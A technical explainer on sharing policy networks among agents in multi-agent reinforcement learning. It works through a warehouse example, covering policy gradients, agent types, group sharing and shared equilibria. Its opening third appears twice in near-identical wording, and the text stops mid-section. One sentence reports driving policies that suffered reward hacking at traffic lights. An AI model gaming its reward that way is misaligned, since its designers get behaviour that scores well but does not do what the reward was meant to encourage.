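# Sharing One Policy Within Groups of Similar Agents and Training the Groups Separately in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

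## Agents, types and the choice of who shares a network

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. A neural network controls each agent, and the designer must decide before training which agents will share a network. A single network can control every agent and train on all their experience, or each agent can have its own network and learn alone. Between these extremes, agents of the same type share a network and their experience, while each type trains separately.

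In an example warehouse, twelve identical carts carry shelves along the floor, and three identical drones scan the stock from above. Each run of the simulator, called an episode, lasts 200 steps, and all fifteen machines act at every step. At the start of training, they act more or less at random.

### Learning from reward

*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (Kwiatkowski, Alvarado and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic loop in terms that fit nearly any setting. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives a reward, which is a number that rates the result. A cart's observation might be a list of numbers for its position, its load and the obstacles next to it. Its actions might be to drive forward, turn left, turn right, and lift or set down a shelf. Its reward might be 1 for every shelf it delivers and 0 the rest of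 the time.

With more than one agent, the usual formal model is the Markov game with partial observation. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, build it from these parts:

- a set of $N$ agents and a set of states of the whole environment;
- for each agent $i$, a set of possible observations and a set of possible actions;
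- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the actions of all agents together;
- for each agent $i$, a reward function $R^i$.

Under partial observation, an agent receives only its own observation, never the full state. Each agent tries to maximize its return, which is the sum of its rewards over the episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If every $R^i$ is the same function, the game is fully cooperative. The transition function takes all agents' actions together, so the best way for a cart to drive depends on what the drones do and changes as they learn. This problem is called non-stationarity.

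A policy network is a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each action. A good policy may need the whole history of observations. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, warns that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse. Designers often give the network a memory for this reason, but what follows applies with or without one.

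Training changes the network's parameters so that actions which led to high returns become more likely. The simplest version of this policy gradient update is

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(o,\,a,\,G)\,\in\,B} G\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

where

- $\theta$ is the list of the network's parameters, and the arrow means "replace with";
- $\alpha$ is a small positive step size;
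- $B$ is the batch of samples collected with the current policy, and $|B|$ is how many there are;
- each sample holds an observation $o$, the action $a$ that an agent took on it, and $G$, the discounted return from that step onward;
- $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the network gives to $a$ on observing $o$;
- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest.

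Suppose a cart gives each of its four actions a probability of 25%, drives forward, and receives a return of 2. Let $\alpha$ be 0.1, and let the only parameters be the four scores from which the network computes its probabilities. The update raises the score for "forward" by 0.15 and lowers the other three by 0.05 each, so the probability of driving forward rises to about 29%. A negative return would have lowered it.

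Single returns are noisy, so most current methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates the return to expect from a given situation. The update then uses the difference between what happened and what the critic predicted, instead of the raw $G$. In these actor-critic methods, the policy network is the actor, and the critic is used only during training.

The formula doesn't depend on which agent collected a sample. A cart's update works just as well on samples from another cart, provided both carts were running the same policy when they collected them. For the learning algorithm, sharing a network therefore mostly means choosing which samples go into $B$.

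### Which agents count as alike

Grouping similar agents, such as carts or drones, requires a definition of how agents differ. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) classifies differences by the part of the game in which they occur. Two agents can differ in what they observe, how the environment affects them, how they affect the environment, and what earns them reward. A fifth category covers differences in learned policy, but these result from training, so they can't be used to group agents beforehand.

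Applied literally, this definition separates too many agents. It compares what two agents would observe in the same global state, and two identical carts in different aisles observe different things. In practice, Hu and colleagues instead measure how much agents differ, and in their test scenario agents from the same group differed much less than agents from different groups.

*On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) gives a cleaner test for whether two agents are of the same type. Suppose carts 3 and 7 swap positions and policies. They are of the same type if cart 7's expected return after the swap equals cart 3's before it, whatever policies all the machines follow. More generally, the swap may also relabel states, actions and observations, as long as the values are relabelled in the same way. No such swap exists between a cart and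 a drone with different numbers of actions, so they are of different types.

Wang and Lawry show that agents can belong to different types even under a common reward, so rewarding all fifteen machines for the same deliveries would not make carts and drones the same type. Because the test covers every policy, two carts that have learned different routes are still one type.

An agent's type is part of the environment, while a group is any set of agents that the designer assigns to one policy network. Groups may match the types, but the designer could also split the carts into two groups of six, or put the drones and carts in the same group.

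### One map, three settings

All of these choices fit into one function. Number the agents $1$ to $N$ and the networks $1$ to $M$, and let

$$\mu : \{1, \dots, N\} \to \{1, \dots, M\}$$

give each agent its network. Agent $i$ acts with network $\mu(i)$, and its samples go into that network's batch. Each network then runs the update above on its own batch.

Full sharing sets $M = 1$, while no sharing sets $M = N$ and gives each agent a different network. Group sharing sets $M$ to the number of groups, which is 2 for a warehouse grouped by type. Fifteen machines can be divided into groups in 1,382,958,545 ways, but debate in the literature is mostly about three of them.

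Christianos and colleagues wrote their 2021 method in this form, with fewer networks than agents, and used a clustering algorithm to choose the map. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training teams of language models, uses the same kind of function to map roles such as planner and coder to models, and the user sets the map. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that changes only the map. The main runs use one network for the whole population, and later runs use one per group, with the same architecture and training procedure, to check whether global sharing caused the failures.

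The terminology is not settled. *UnityMAS-O* calls the middle setting partial sharing, whereas Hu and colleagues list group sharing and partial sharing separately. Their convention is more useful because it leaves "partial sharing" free for designs in which agents share some of a network's parameters and keep others of their own, which $\mu$ cannot express because it assigns whole networks.

Suppose each policy network has 18,000 parameters, about as many as the network with two layers of 128 units that Christianos and colleagues used in 2021. The links between the two layers account for 16,384 of them. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports two layers of 128 units. One sample is one machine's experience of one step, so an episode yields 15 × 200 = 3,000 samples.

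| Scheme | Networks | Parameters in all | Samples per network per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | 1 | 18,000 | 3,000 |
| Group sharing | 2 | 36,000 | 2,400 (carts), 600 (drones) |
| No sharing | 15 | 270,000 | 200 |

The total is 3,000 in every row because sharing changes how many networks divide the experience without adding any. *Per-Shipment Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intermodal Freight Routing Under Hurricane Disruption* (2026) puts the gain from a common network at a factor equal to the number of agents, which for the warehouse means an increase from 200 to 3,000. I would treat that factor as an upper limit on the information gained, because fifteen machines in the same episode encounter many of the same events.

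## Agents, types and the choice of who shares a network

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in one environment. A neural network controls each agent, and before training starts a designer has to decide how many networks to use and which agents will use each one. A single network can control every agent and train on all their experience, or each agent can have its own network and learn alone. A third option is for agents of the same type to share a network and their experience, while each type trains separately.

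For example, in a simulated warehouse, twelve identical carts carry shelves along the floor and three identical drones scan the stock from above. Each run of the simulator, called an episode, lasts 200 steps, and all fifteen machines act at every step. At the start of training, they act more or less at random.

### Learning from reward

*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (Kwiatkowski, Alvarado and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic reinforcement learning loop in terms that fit nearly any setting. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives a reward, a number that rates the result. A cart's observation might be a list of numbers for its position, its load and the obstacles next to it. Its actions might be to drive forward, turn left, turn right, and lift or set down a shelf. Its reward might be 1 for every shelf it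 delivers and 0 the rest of the time.

With more than one agent, the usual formal model is the Markov game with partial observation. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, build it from these parts:

- a set of $N$ agents and a set of states of the whole environment;
- for each agent $i$, a set of possible observations and a set of possible actions;
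- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the actions of all agents together;
- for each agent $i$, a reward function $R^i$.

"Partial observation" means that an agent receives only its own observation, not the full state. Each agent tries to maximize its return, which is the sum of its rewards over the episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If every $R^i$ is the same function, the game is fully cooperative. The transition function takes all the agents' actions as input, so the best way for a cart to drive depends on what the drones do and changes as the drones learn. This problem is called non-stationarity.

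A policy network is a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each action. A good policy may need the whole history of observations. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, warns that policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than those that use the full history. Designers therefore often give the network a memory. The discussion below applies to networks with or without one.

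Training changes the network's parameters so that actions which led to high returns become more likely. The simplest version of this policy gradient update is

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(o,\,a,\,G)\,\in\,B} G\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

where

- $\theta$ is the list of the network's parameters, and the arrow means "replace with";
- $\alpha$ is a small positive step size;
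- $B$ is the batch of samples that agents collected with the current policy, and $|B|$ is how many there are;
- each sample holds an observation $o$, the action $a$ that an agent took on it, and $G$, the discounted return from that step onward;
- $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the network gives to $a$ when the observation is $o$;
- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest.

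Suppose a cart gives each of its four actions a probability of 25%, drives forward, and collects a return of 2. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the only parameters are the four scores from which the network computes its probabilities, the update raises the score for "forward" by 0.15 and lowers the other three by 0.05 each. The probability of driving forward rises to about 29%. A negative return would have lowered it.

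Single returns are noisy, so many methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates the expected return from a given situation. The update then uses the difference between what happened and what the critic predicted, instead of the raw $G$. These are called actor-critic methods, and the policy network is the actor. The critic is not needed after training.

The formula doesn't depend on which agent collected a sample. A cart's update works just as well on samples from another cart, provided both ran the same policy when the samples were collected. For the learning algorithm, sharing a network is therefore mostly a matter of which samples go into $B$.

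### Which agents count as alike

Grouping agents such as carts and drones by similarity requires a definition of how agents differ. In *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025) list five kinds of difference: what agents observe, how the environment affects them, how they affect the environment, what earns them reward, and what policy they follow. Differences in policy arise during training, so they can't help decide beforehand which agents are alike.

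Taken literally, this definition separates too many agents. It compares what two agents would observe in the same global state, so two identical carts count as different if they stand in different aisles. In practice, Hu and colleagues instead measure how much agents differ, and in their test scenario agents from the same group differed much less than agents from different groups.

*On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) gives a cleaner definition of type. Carts 3 and 7 are of the same type if, after they swap positions and policies, cart 7 can expect exactly the return that cart 3 could expect before, whatever policies the machines follow. The swap may also relabel states, actions and observations, as long as the values are relabelled in the same way. No such swap is possible between a cart and a drone with different numbers of actions,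 so they are of different types.

Wang and Lawry show that agents can belong to different types even under a common reward, so rewarding all fifteen warehouse machines for the same deliveries would not make carts and drones the same type. Because the test covers every policy, two carts that have learned different routes are still the same type.

Types are part of the environment, whereas the designer chooses the groups by assigning a set of agents to each policy network. The groups may match the types, but the designer could also split the carts into two groups of six or put the drones in the same group as the carts.

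### One map, three settings

All of these choices fit into one function. Number the agents $1$ to $N$ and the networks $1$ to $M$, and let

$$\mu : \{1, \dots, N\} \to \{1, \dots, M\}$$

give each agent its network. Agent $i$ acts with network $\mu(i)$, and its samples go into that network's batch. Each network then runs the update above on its own batch.

Full sharing sets $M = 1$, and no sharing sets $M = N$, with a different network for each agent. Group sharing sets $M$ to the number of groups, which is 2 for a warehouse grouped by type. There are 1,382,958,545 ways to divide fifteen machines into groups, but researchers mostly debate full sharing, no sharing and grouping by type.

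Christianos and colleagues wrote their 2021 method in this form, with fewer networks than agents, and used a clustering algorithm to choose the map. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training teams of language models, maps roles such as planner and coder to models and lets the user set the map. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the map to test whether global sharing causes the failures of cooperation, comparing one network for a whole population with one network per group while keeping everything else fixed.

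The terminology is not settled. *UnityMAS-O* calls the middle setting partial sharing, whereas Hu and colleagues list group sharing and partial sharing separately. Their convention is more useful because it leaves "partial sharing" free for designs in which agents share some of a network's parameters and keep others of their own. $\mu$ cannot express those designs because it assigns whole networks.

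In this example, each policy network has 18,000 parameters, about what Christianos and colleagues used in one of their 2021 experiments for a network with two layers of 128 units. The links between the two layers account for 16,384 of them. More recently, *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also used two layers of 128 units. One sample is one machine's experience of one step, so an episode yields 15 × 200 = 3,000 samples.

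| Scheme | Networks | Parameters in all | Samples per network per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | 1 | 18,000 | 3,000 |
| Group sharing | 2 | 36,000 | 2,400 (carts), 600 (drones) |
| No sharing | 15 | 270,000 | 200 |

The total is 3,000 samples in every row, because sharing only changes how many networks divide them. *Per-Shipment Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intermodal Freight Routing Under Hurricane Disruption* (2026) puts the gain from a common network at a factor equal to the number of agents. For the warehouse's fifteen machines, that is an increase from 200 to 3,000 samples per network. The factor is probably an upper limit on the information gained, because machines in the same episode encounter many of the same events.

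Moving from no sharing to group sharing gives a cart's network twelve times the samples and a drone's network three times. Full sharing then adds only a quarter to the carts' samples but multiplies the drones' by five, and all the samples added for the drones come from carts. Much of the dispute is about whether a drone learns anything useful from a cart's experience. The parameter column matters less in a simulator, where 270,000 is a trivial number, but it matters a great deal when each network is a language model.

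The idea of a common policy predates deep learning. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared simulated hunters that learned independently with hunters that shared a policy, and found that two hunters sharing a policy learned faster but ended up performing no better. Deep-learning researchers adopted policy sharing around 2016 and 2017, including Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017) in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

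Both of the later papers add each agent's index to its observation, which is called agent indication. Two carts that share a network already behave differently when they observe different things, and the index lets them behave differently even when they observe the same thing. For the warehouse, the index could be fifteen numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. Feeding it into a layer of 128 units adds 1,920 parameters, which are not included in the table.

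### Parameters, experience and critics

Researchers often combine parameter sharing with pooled experience and a centralised critic, partly because one label, "centralised training for decentralised execution", covers all three. It means that agents act on their own information but train with help that they will not have during execution. Amato applies the label broadly, to network parameters, other agents' policies and a joint estimate of value. When an experiment changes several of these at once, researchers cannot tell which of them mattered.

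Pooling experience means training a network on samples from several agents. Designers usually combine it with a shared network, but neither requires the other. A designer could train a network on only one cart's samples and copy it to the other eleven, which shares parameters without pooling experience. In *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020), each agent instead keeps its own networks and trains them on every agent's samples. Other agents' samples come from different policies, so the method weights each one by the probability that the learner's network gives the action, divided by the probability that the acting agent's network gave it. With the twelve carts, this would train twelve separate networks, each on 2,400 samples an episode instead of 200.

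In *Comparative Study of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms in Parameterized Action Reinforcement Learning*, Bapoo and Nyirenda (2026) separate the choices in much the same way. Their three, five or ten learners share one store of past samples but keep separate policy and value networks, and there is no centralised critic. However, their method then merges the learners' actions into a single action, so the learners are closer to an ensemble than to a team of agents.

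A centralised critic is a value estimator that receives information from several agents during training. In the warehouse, it might take in all fifteen observations while each cart still acts on its own. A centralised critic works with any map $\mu$. In the freight-routing work, all transport hubs share one policy network under both IPPO and MAPPO, which differ only in the critic. The older MADDPG method combines centralised critics with a separate policy for every agent. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in theory, centralised critics do not improve cooperation over decentralised ones, although their values may be easier to learn.

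If the carts and drones in the warehouse train fully separately, the carts share parameters and experience among themselves, the drones do the same, and no critic spans both groups. Each group trains independently, updating from its own experience and treating the other group as part of the environment. Adding a critic that spans both groups would keep the two policy networks, but the groups would no longer train independently. The carts' operator would have to hand over observations, and often actions, during training, but not the policy parameters, which are what policy privacy protects.

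## The case for one network shared by all agents

Machines in one building, or drivers on the same roads, have to learn many of the same things. A network shared by all the agents can learn these things once, from every agent's experience, and the designer can include whatever distinguishes one agent from another in the network's input.

### The deep-learning version

In 2017, Gupta and colleagues compared three ways to train a cooperative team: a centralised policy, a separate policy for each agent (which they call concurrent training), and one policy shared by all agents with agent indication. The centralised policy takes in every agent's observation and chooses all the actions together. For example, twelve carts with four actions each have 4¹² = 16,777,216 joint actions. Choosing each cart's action separately cuts the network's outputs to 48, but the joint observation still grows with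 each added agent.

Their algorithm, PS-TRPO, adapts a single-agent method called trust region policy optimisation. At iteration $k$, all agents act with the current parameters $\theta_k$, and the algorithm looks for new parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid o, m)}{\pi_{\theta_k}(a \mid o, m)}\,A_{\theta_k}(o, m, a)\right]$$

This is the single-agent formula with an added index $m$ for the agent. $A$ is the advantage, the gap between the actual and predicted return. The fraction exceeds 1 when the new parameters make the action more likely. A cap limits how far the action probabilities can move in one iteration, which seems especially useful here because one update changes every agent's behaviour at once.

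In one test, eight pursuers chased 30 randomly moving evaders on a 16 × 16 grid. Shared and separate policies both did better than a centralised one, both in this test and in two tasks with continuous movement. Gupta and colleagues preferred sharing because it scaled best. They then trained 200 pursuers on a 128 × 128 grid, where at least 16 had to occupy the same cell to make a capture. Without sharing, that task would need 200 networks, each trained on a two-hundredth of the experience.

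However, the learners within each task were all of the same type, and Gupta and colleagues recommended sharing for homogeneous agents. With only one type, full sharing and grouping by type are the same, so these results can't show which is better. The case for sharing across types comes from later work.

### How a label separates the agents

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes agent indication, the index added to each observation, as part of the usual technique. In the warehouse, it works as follows:

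1. At every step, the program appends the agent's fifteen-number label to its observation.
2. The first layer multiplies each input by a set of weights. All but one of the label's numbers are 0, so the label's only effect is to add one fixed list of 128 numbers, a different list for each agent.
3. Each unit in the layer outputs zero if its total is negative. The added numbers therefore help decide which units are active, and the later layers receive different inputs for different agents.

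In symbols, the first layer computes

$$h = \max(0,\; W o + b + u_i)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are common to all agents and $u_i$ is agent $i$'s list. A sample from cart 3 changes $u_3$ and the common parameters but leaves every other agent's list alone. Each agent thus has 128 parameters that only its own samples train, next to about 18,000 that everyone's samples train.

The label can also identify only the agent's type. Two labels, one for carts and one for drones, need 256 parameters instead of 1,920, but two carts with the same observation then have the same action probabilities. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses individual labels so that agents that share a network can take on different roles.

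### One policy can represent them all

Can one policy be as good as the best set of separate policies? Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it can. Suppose that no observation is possible for more than one agent. Every observation $\omega$ then reveals which agent $i$ received it, and a single policy can look up what that agent's own policy would do:

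$$\pi(a \mid \omega) = \begin{cases}\pi_i(a \mid \omega) & \text{if } a \text{ is one of agent } i\text{'s actions}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This exactly reproduces any set of agent policies, including the optimal ones. Most games don't meet the condition, since two carts can easily have the same observation. Agent indication fixes that by replacing $\omega$ with the pair $(\omega, i)$, which no two agents can share, and leaves the rest of the game unchanged.

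Terry and colleagues describe the result as proof that agent indication allows "convergence to optimal policies", but they prove something weaker. They show that a suitable function exists, and no step of the proof involves training. A large enough network can approximate such a function, but they don't establish how large it must be. A network made of fifteen complete networks side by side, with the agent's index choosing among them, would satisfy the theorem while using as many parameters as fifteen separate networks.

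Gradient training may also fail to find the function, because an update that helps a drone can change parameters that a cart relies on. This is called interference, and a larger network doesn't necessarily prevent it, as a later section on simulated teams shows. The proof also takes each agent's optimal policy as given, but the best policy for a cart depends on what the other machines do, and the proof doesn't address how a team finds a good combination of policies.

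### Fitting a cart and a drone into one network

A neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, but agents of different types often differ in how many numbers they observe and how many actions they have. Terry and colleagues solve this by padding the shorter lists with zeros. Suppose a cart observes six numbers and has four actions, while a drone observes four numbers and has six actions. The drone's observation then gets two extra zeros, and the shared network has eight inputs, six for the observation and two for the type label.

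| Input | Cart | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position, east | Position, east |
| 2 | Position, north | Position, north |
| 3 | Load (0 or 1) | Height in metres |
| 4 | Obstacle ahead (0 or 1) | Distance to nearest unscanned shelf |
| 5 | Obstacle to the left (0 or 1) | 0 |
| 6 | Obstacle to the right (0 or 1) | 0 |
| 7, 8 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

A loaded cart at position (3, 7) with nothing in its way receives the inputs 3, 7, 1, 0, 0, 0. A drone one metre above the same spot, beside an unscanned shelf, receives the same six numbers. Without the label, the network would have to give both machines the same output.

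The network outputs six probabilities, and the cart uses the first four. If an untrained network gives each output 1/6, the cart's four add up to 2/3, so the program rescales them to 1/4 each. With two layers of 128 units, this network has 18,438 parameters, about half as many as two separate networks.

Padding to the longest list saves space, but it gives some outputs two meanings. The fourth output is "lift or set down a shelf" for a cart and "climb" for a drone. The alternative is to give every distinct action its own output. Terry and colleagues consider this wasteful, since agent types with no actions in common would need a very long list. In the warehouse, it takes seven outputs and 129 more parameters, and "forward" becomes the same output for both machines. The extra parameters seem worthwhile, because the point of sharing is for one machine to learn from the other.

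Meneghetti and Bianchi (2021), in *Specializing Communication in Heterogeneous Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning using Agent Class Information*, applied padding to teams of mixed units in the game StarCraft. Their network estimates a value for each action instead of a probability. The program ignores the values of actions a unit doesn't have, both when choosing the unit's action and when computing the training error. In the warehouse, a cart's experience would therefore never directly train the output for "scan". Their earlier design had separate input and output modules for each class of unit, and they report that training became faster with modules shared by all classes. Their experiments don't measure this speedup, however, because they varied how the units communicate instead.

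Terry and colleagues tested their methods on five games in which agents observe images. In Prospector, two types of agents with different observations and actions work together to collect gold and bank it. After tuning, the best score was 40.1 with an extra image layer, all black or all white, as the label for the agent's type, and 12.2 with an inverted copy of the image as the label. In a game with two identical agents, six of the ten best configurations had no label. Other training settings varied along with the labels, so the labels may not fully explain these results. The tests show that a padded shared network can learn a task with two types of agents, but Terry and colleagues did not compare it with separate networks.

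### What a shared policy settles on

When agents have different goals, there may be no single outcome that is best for all of them. The usual standard is then a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one per agent, where no agent can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy. In *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) asked what replaces this standard when all agents use one policy.

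In one simulated market, five to ten merchants trade with 500 customers. A merchant's type $\lambda_i$ is a list of numbers describing it, such as the share of customers it can reach and its tolerance for holding stock. Each merchant draws its type at the start of each episode from a probability distribution whose parameters are its supertype $\Lambda_i$. One supertype might give a merchant a 30% chance of a connection to each customer in some group, so the number of connections varies between episodes. All merchants use the same policy $\pi(a \mid s, \lambda)$, where $s$ is what the merchant can observe. Agent indication is the special case in which the type is always the agent's index.

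The theory relies on two symmetry assumptions. An agent's reward must stay the same if the other agents are reordered along with their situations, actions and types. Reordering the agents in the environment must also only reorder what happens next. Under these assumptions, two agents with the same supertype and policy have the same expected return.

Let $V_{\Lambda_i}(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the expected return of agent $i$ when it follows $\pi_1$ and everyone else follows $\pi_2$. The average over all $n$ agents is

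$$\widehat V(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_{\Lambda_i}(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

Vadori and colleagues prove that the policy gradient from everyone's pooled experience is, on average, the gradient of $\widehat V$ with respect to $\pi_1$ alone, taken where both policies are the current one. In effect, training picks an agent at random, improves its policy while the others stay fixed, and then copies the new policy to everyone. The process can stop at a shared equilibrium, a policy $\pi^*$ such that

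$$\widehat V(\pi, \pi^*) \le \widehat V(\pi^*, \pi^*) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

This is a Nash equilibrium of an imaginary game between two players who each submit a policy without knowing which agent it will control. Vadori and colleagues compare it to writing a chess program that has to play both sides well, because a coin toss will decide who plays white only after the program is written.

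Convergence depends on a condition called extended transitivity. There must be a bounded measure of skill, $T$, that rises whenever a lone agent finds a better policy. More exactly, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there must be a $\delta > 0$ such that

$$\widehat V(\pi', \pi) - \widehat V(\pi, \pi) > \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad T(\pi') - T(\pi) > \delta$$

If $T$ lies between 0 and 10 and $\delta$ is 0.1, training can make fewer than 100 such improvements. After the last one, no change of policy gains more than $\varepsilon$. Rock-paper-scissors fails the condition because paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors, so $T$ would have to rise with each switch and still return to its starting value.

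Vadori, Ardon and colleagues (2022) show in *Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations* that shared equilibria are the same as ordinary ones when each agent's type is its own index. If agents draw their types at random, shared equilibria essentially correspond to symmetric Bayesian Nash equilibria, in which all agents have the same plan for every type they might draw. Two agents with the same type and history must then have the same action probabilities, which excludes ordinary equilibria in which identical agents take different roles.

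For example, two carts stand at opposite ends of an aisle that fits only one. Each must go or wait, and both earn 1 if exactly one goes and 0 otherwise. If the carts can have different policies, the best equilibria are those where one goes and the other waits, so both earn 1. If they share a policy and receive identical inputs, the only shared equilibrium is for each to go with probability 1/2, which earns 0.5 on average. If each cart's input includes its index, "cart 1 goes, cart 2 waits" becomes a shared equilibrium too.

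The aisle also violates extended transitivity. When both carts wait, one gains by going, but once both carts adopt that policy, one gains by switching back to waiting. Small gradient steps would still settle at a 1/2 chance of going if the carts' inputs are identical, so extended transitivity is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the 2022 market, the shared policy's reward rose during training without the cycles that a violation would produce.

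These guarantees don't extend to neural networks trained by gradient descent. The 2022 proof that gradient steps converge applies to a policy stored as a table, with a separate parameter for every combination of state, type and action. It also holds the traders on the other side of the market fixed. The theory is the most careful defence of policy sharing, but the simulator shares policies only within groups. Dealers, who quote prices, share one network and their clients share another, because the two classes observe different things and take different actions.

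### Where the case is strongest

Full sharing has a clear advantage when types vary continuously. If two dealers have risk aversions of 0.5 and 1, their experience helps a common network choose actions for a dealer at 0.6. Two agents almost never draw exactly the same type from a continuous range, so a designer who wanted one network per type would have to divide the range at arbitrary points. An agent's type may also fall in a different part of the range in the next episode.

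In driving simulators, one shared policy can control drivers with different styles. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained such a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic with a system called Gigaflow. One set of parameters controls every agent, and each agent draws new weights for goals such as comfort, speed and avoiding collisions in every episode. The weights are part of the agent's observation, so the policy covers a continuous range of driving styles. *TerraTransfer* (2026) varies its drivers in the same way. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, confirm that conditioning on rewards produces the intended variety. Their policies scored below Gigaflow's, which they attribute to problems such as reward hacking at traffic lights.

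Sharing across types also helps when there are many types with few members each. If the warehouse's fifteen machines belonged to five types of three, grouping by type would give each network 600 samples per episode, while a single common network would get 3,000. If there were fifteen types, grouping by type would give every machine its own network, which is the same as not sharing.

Common skills matter most, and they are often easier to find in perception than in action. In *SHRED*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars, pedestrians and cyclists together. All three types share the parts of the network that process roads, traffic signals and nearby agents, but each has its own memory and its own layers for choosing actions. This partial sharing scored 0.631 on a benchmark of realistic traffic, against 0.619 for Gigaflow. A version with no separate parts scored 0.604, but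 it also gave all road users the same rewards and dynamics. In a related test, making only the dynamics uniform lowered the score by 0.003 and making only the rewards uniform lowered it by 0.007, while making everything uniform lowered it by 0.035. Sharing the action layers may account for some of that drop, but uniform dynamics and rewards could also lower the score by more in combination than the sum of their separate effects.

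## The case for one network per type, trained separately

Two carts observe, move and earn reward in the same way, so either can learn directly from the other's experience. A cart may also learn something about the building from a drone's experience, but that experience would train a shared network for decisions that only drones face. Grouping by type pools the data of all twelve carts and keeps the drones' data out of their network. This makes sense if the carts lose little by not learning from the drones' data.

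### The training loop

In the warehouse, each type has its own policy network and critic. Training repeats five steps:

1. **Collect.** All fifteen machines act together for one or more episodes, the carts with the carts' network and the drones with the drones' network.
2. **Sort.** The program puts the carts' samples in one batch and the drones' samples in another.
3. **Compute advantages.** Each type's critic predicts returns for that type only. Within each batch, the program subtracts the average advantage and divides by the standard deviation.
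4. **Update.** Each network takes a step on its own batch.
5. **Repeat.** The program discards both batches, since they came from the old policies, and collects new ones.

*Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) writes the policy gradient for agents with a common policy as a sum over agents and time steps. Group sharing restricts the sum to the agents $I_k$ of one type:

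$$g_k = \frac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{i \in I_k}\sum_{t} A_{i,t}\,\nabla_{\theta_k}\log \pi_{\theta_k}(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})$$

Here $B_k$ is the batch for type $k$, $\theta_k$ denotes its network's parameters, and $A_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s advantage at step $t$. The two types affect each other only in step 1, through the environment.

Step 3 matters because types can earn rewards on different scales. Suppose the standard deviation of the advantages is 10 for carts and 1 for drones. Standardising all 3,000 samples together would divide every advantage by about 9. A typical cart sample would then have an advantage of 1.1 and a typical drone sample 0.11, so the drones would barely affect a shared update. Chang and colleagues standardise advantages by type for this reason, although their road users share part of a network.

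Other researchers use similar loops. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) shares policy and value networks among agents with identical observation and action spaces, and reports that this makes learning more efficient. Christianos and colleagues use clustering to group agents. Market simulators often train one policy for each type of trader.

### What twelve carts' experience is worth

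*Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (Mavroudis, Palmer et al., 2025) describes the benefit of sharing a policy as multiplying the training batch by the number of matching agents. The number of samples does grow by that factor, but how much information they add depends on how strongly the agents' returns are correlated.

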